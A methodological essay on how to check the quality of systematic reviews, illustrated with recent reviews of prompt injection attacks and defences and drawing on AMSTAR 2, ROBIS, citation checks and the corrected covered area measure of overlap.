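A statement that two people worked independently may apply to only part of a review. Geng, Xu and colleagues worked in pairs to apply their quality checklist, but for data extraction two authors split the studies and a third checked the results. They don't say who screened the 586 studies. They also describe an extraction form with 23 fields, but the groups of fields they list add up to 27.

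Most teams don't release the data readers need to check the extraction. *Research Artifacts in Secondary Studies* (2025) found that 169 of 537 software engineering reviews (31.5%) had released research materials. The share varied widely between journals. For example, it was 10 of 23 in *Software and Systems Modeling* but 1 of 12 in *Software: Practice & Experience*.

*Data extraction dataset for a systematic literature review on prompt-based attacks* (Mesquita, 2026) is a good example of what to release. The files cover 89 studies, with 31 fields that include the threat model and the measures of success. A second file records which reviewer completed each step for each study. The description gives the search string, so readers can criticise that too. The string requires either "vulnerability" or "mitigation" alongside the name of an attack, so it would miss a paper that uses only the term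 "defences".

Even a plain list of included studies helps readers check a review. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the titles of all 94 of its studies. One of them, "On adaptive attacks to adversarial example defenses", is about image classifiers, so a reader can reasonably ask why it counts as a study of language models.

Readers can check that cited papers exist by following Le's procedure, which was to look up every DOI or arXiv number and compare the first author, year, title and, for DOIs, the venue with the citation. One number did not resolve, and another belonged to an unrelated paper. Proofreading would not have caught the second error, because the citation looked correct. Le later found the intended paper by searching for its title instead of trying to repair the number.

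A cited paper may exist but not support the claim. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) lists adaptive attack results for six detectors and attributes them to Nasr and colleagues. Two of them, TaskTracker and an instruction detector, are not among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues re-tested. The figures for the other four differ from those that Nasr and colleagues report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, most widely for PIGuard (89% instead of 71%). The numbers may come from another model, but the table doesn't name one.

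A reader can check a review without opening every source. It is best to start with the few figures on which the conclusions depend, then check a random sample of the rest. If 20 randomly chosen citations are all sound, up to about 14% of the others could still be wrong, by the calculation used earlier for failed attacks.

### Labels

Maloyan and Namiot call their paper an SoK and describe a "meta-analysis" of 78 studies, but they did not pool the results of those 78 studies, and they took their success rates and defence evaluations mainly from three sources. Their abstract lists 42 attack techniques and 18 defences, while their introduction lists 31 and 12. The abstract also dates the studies from 2021 to 2026, although they restricted their search to 2024 and 2025. Any of these discrepancies could be left over from an earlier draft, but readers can't tell which numbers to cite.

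Gulyamov, Gulyamov and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks in Large Language Models and AI Agent Systems*, describe the collection and selection of their 45 sources as "systematic", but they name no database and give no search string in their account of the method. "Narrative review" would be a fairer label. Ulurmak and Kurban's label, "systematic narrative review", is more accurate.

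A review's description of its evidence also needs checking. Geng, Xu and colleagues describe all 128 studies as peer-reviewed in their abstract, but their criteria also admit "high-quality arXiv preprints". A preprint such as Google's CaMeL was therefore eligible, so a rule against preprints can't explain why their best protection figure is lower than CaMeL's published result.

### AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS

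Medical researchers have standard tools for appraising reviews. AMSTAR 2, published in 2017, consists of 16 questions about reviews of healthcare interventions. Seven of them are critical. They ask whether the reviewers:

- set out their methods in a protocol beforehand
- searched thoroughly
- listed the excluded studies and justified each exclusion
- assessed the risk of bias in the included studies
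- used suitable methods for any pooling
- allowed for bias when interpreting the results
- considered whether unpublished results could change the answer

Appraisers use the tool to rate their confidence in the review, not to calculate a score. One critical flaw reduces the rating to "low", and two or more reduce it to "critically low".

ROBIS, from 2016, is a tool for assessing the risk that a review's conclusions are biased. The appraiser looks for problems in the eligibility criteria, search and selection, data collection and appraisal, and synthesis. The overall judgement depends partly on whether the reviewers took those problems into account in their conclusions. A review with a narrow search and suitably narrow conclusions can therefore be rated better under ROBIS than under AMSTAR 2.

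By the standard rules of AMSTAR 2, Correia and colleagues would probably get the lowest rating. Their methods section mentions a protocol but no registration, counts the exclusions under each criterion without listing the papers, and describes no assessment of bias in individual studies. Many computing reviews would fare no better, so the overall rating does little to separate the careful ones from the careless. The answers to individual questions are more useful, especially those about duplicate screening, excluded studies and conflicts of interest, which apply to security without any change. Others fit poorly:

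| What the medical tools ask | Problem in AI security | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| Did the team search trial registries? | Researchers don't normally register tests of defences in advance | Did it search arXiv and company reports? |
| Did it search within 24 months of finishing? | Two years is far too long | Did it search again just before submission? |
| Did the studies assign patients to treatments at random? | Testers can run the same attacks with and without a defence | Was the attack adaptive, who ran it, and was there an undefended baseline? |
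| Did the team test statistically for missing results? | The usual tests need many comparable effects with known margins of error | Did it look for later re-tests of each defence? |

### Five reviews of prompt injection

Comparing reviews of one subject can expose problems that are invisible in any one of them. Ambrosino, of the University of Salerno, screened 207 studies of prompt injection and kept 56. Four other recent reviews cover much the same ground:

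| Review | Question | Sources | Period searched | Studies | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correia and colleagues | Which defences exist, including those against jailbreaks, and does NIST's taxonomy cover them? | Scopus, references in the NIST report, 17 later additions | Up to August 2025 | 88 | The taxonomy needs new categories, and published results are hard to compare |
| Wang and colleagues | How do attacks on agents work, and how well do defences handle them? | Google Scholar | Up to 20 October 2025 | 41 on defences, plus 37 on attacks | No defence they tested is trustworthy, useful and fast at once |
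| Ambrosino | What types of attack, new techniques and defences are there? | ACM Digital Library, ScienceDirect and Web of Science, among others | Not stated in the abstract | 56 | Threats change quickly, and the field needs standard classifications and tests |
| Geng, Xu and colleagues | What attacks and defences exist, why are models vulnerable, and how do researchers measure this? | Nine databases, including arXiv | January 2022 to 4 August 2025 | 128 | The causes lie in how models work, and defences have large gaps against new attacks |
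| Gulyamov and colleagues | How do attacks work on models and agents, and what has happened in real incidents? | None named | January 2023 to October 2025 | 45 | No single defence is enough, so developers need several layers |

The reviews broadly agree that the available defences are incomplete, but this is weak confirmation, because almost any sample of the literature would support such a general claim. They differ on more specific points, such as how much work exists on defences against indirect injection.

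Correia and colleagues claim, in a preprint dated 27 January 2026, to have written the first systematic review of defences against prompt injection. But Geng and Xu's team had posted a review on 18 December 2025 that also follows Kitchenham's guidelines and covers defences as one of four questions. Correia and colleagues' claim is true only if "first" means the first review devoted entirely to defences. Ambrosino's claim to the first systematic review of prompt injection as a whole can't be defended this way. Neither claim is a reason to trust a review more, and a team that searched again for rival reviews before posting would probably have dropped or narrowed it.

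### Measuring the overlap

Similar conclusions don't show that the reviewers read the same papers. Medical researchers who compare reviews often measure this with the corrected covered area:

corrected covered area = (N − r) ÷ (r × c − r)

Here c is the number of reviews, r is the number of different papers they include, and N is the total number of inclusions, counting a paper once for each review that includes it. The result is 0% if the reviews share no papers and 100% if they all include the same ones. In the replication described earlier, of a review on collaboration between industry and universities, one team included 22 papers, the other included 43, and they shared 20. N is therefore 65 and r is 45, which gives 20 ÷ 45, or 44%.

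Nobody seems to have counted the papers that the five prompt injection reviews share, but the reviews' sizes set an upper limit on the overlap. They have 395 inclusions in total, counting Wang and colleagues' papers on attacks. If every paper in the four smaller reviews also appeared in the largest, there would be 128 distinct papers (r) and the overlap would be 267 ÷ 512, or 52%. The true overlap is almost certainly lower, because Geng, Xu and colleagues stopped searching in early August and two of the other teams continued into October.

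Calculating the exact overlap requires lists of included studies. Correia and colleagues list their 88 studies in an appendix, and Mesquita's spreadsheet lists 89. These nearly identical totals don't show how many studies the reviews share, but a reader could find out in an afternoon by matching up different versions of the same paper and comparing the two lists.

### When two teams review one topic

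*How reliable are systematic reviews in empirical software engineering?* (MacDonell, Shepperd and colleagues, 2010) tested repeatability more directly by comparing two independent reviews of whether companies can estimate the cost of software projects as well from other companies' data as from their own. The two teams reached similar findings, and MacDonell and colleagues concluded that the review was reliable in this case. Wohlin later used the same topic to test citation chasing.

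The test was favourable because the topic was narrow. The reviewers were also experts who had split themselves into two teams, so they probably shared habits and knowledge that strangers would not.

*On the Reliability of Mapping Studies in Software Engineering* (Wohlin, Runeson and colleagues, 2013) compares two maps of the research on testing software product lines, which are families of related programs built from shared parts. The two teams had worked without knowing about each other. They included different sets of papers and classified some of the shared papers differently. Wohlin, Runeson and colleagues concluded that nobody should take the reliability of mapping studies for granted. Members of both teams took part in the comparison, so it could use details missing from the published maps, but they were also judging their own work.

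| | MacDonell and colleagues | Wohlin, Runeson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Type of review | Systematic review | Mapping study |
| Research question | Shared | Set separately by each team |
| Relationship between the teams | Colleagues in one project | Unaware of each other |
| What agreed | The findings | The topic, and some of the papers |
| What differed | Not enough to change the findings | Papers included and their classification |

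The two cases don't establish that a shared question makes reviews repeatable, because they also differ in the type of review, the breadth of the topic and how well the teams knew each other. Each is also a single comparison. They do show that sharing a topic is not enough to make reviews repeatable, and the five prompt injection reviews share only a topic.

### Why reviews differ

To find out why two reviews include different papers, a reader can take each paper that appears in only one and ask three questions about the other:

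1. **Did its question cover the paper?** A defence against jailbreaks belongs in Correia and colleagues' review but not in Wang and colleagues'. This difference is legitimate.
2. **Did its search find the paper?** Preprints made up at least 43% of Geng, Xu and colleagues' search results, counting only those from arXiv itself, while the three databases that Ambrosino names mostly cover published work. A reader can rerun a published search string to check.
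3. **Did a reviewer reject it?** If the paper was within the question and among the results, the difference comes from judgement. Confirming this requires a list of excluded papers with reasons.

The share of papers kept can't replace the third question. Correia and colleagues kept 28% of their initial records and Ambrosino kept 27%, but the rate depends on how many irrelevant papers the search returned, so these figures could come from either strict or lenient screening.

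Definitions can make it hard to tell which decisions follow from the review question and which rest on judgement. Geng, Xu and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection but include "jailbreak" in their search string, so they had to decide many cases individually. Gulyamov and colleagues cite OWASP, a software security organisation, for the same distinction but treat direct injection and jailbreaking as one category in their own classification.

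Two versions of one review give the clearest example of judgement. Gulyamov and colleagues' preprint of November 2025 has the same title as the published article and covers the same period. The preprint reports more than 120 peer-reviewed papers in its abstract and 142 primary sources in its methods section, while the article reports 45. The question and the dates didn't change, so the reviewers must have changed what they counted or selected. Peer review may have prompted a more honest count. But the final conclusion in the abstract is word for word the same in both versions, which suggests that it didn't depend on the sources that were no longer counted.

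### Checking structured syntheses

Most of the checks also work for a structured critical synthesis. Its citations should be real and its totals consistent, and the team should publish its coding scheme and the codes for each paper. Readers can then recode a few papers, as they can with Wang and colleagues' table of 37 attacks. They can also regrade conclusions if the reviewer defines the grades, as Le does. Le discloses that one person did all the coding and that the full search record is not yet public, which breaks a rule in Le's own protocol. Le also rates any claim based only on an abstract or a structured record as moderate at best.

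Two teams are unlikely to choose the same papers for a synthesis, because they choose by judgement. A second team can instead test the search and selection by applying the published coding scheme to papers the first team left out and seeing whether the argument still holds. For example, Wang and colleagues argue that researchers still test defences mainly against hand-written attacks. Another team could code 30 defence papers from outside their collection, drawn at random from a fresh search. If most of those papers tested defences against attacks generated by automatic search, the argument would be in doubt, even if Wang and colleagues had coded all their own papers correctly.
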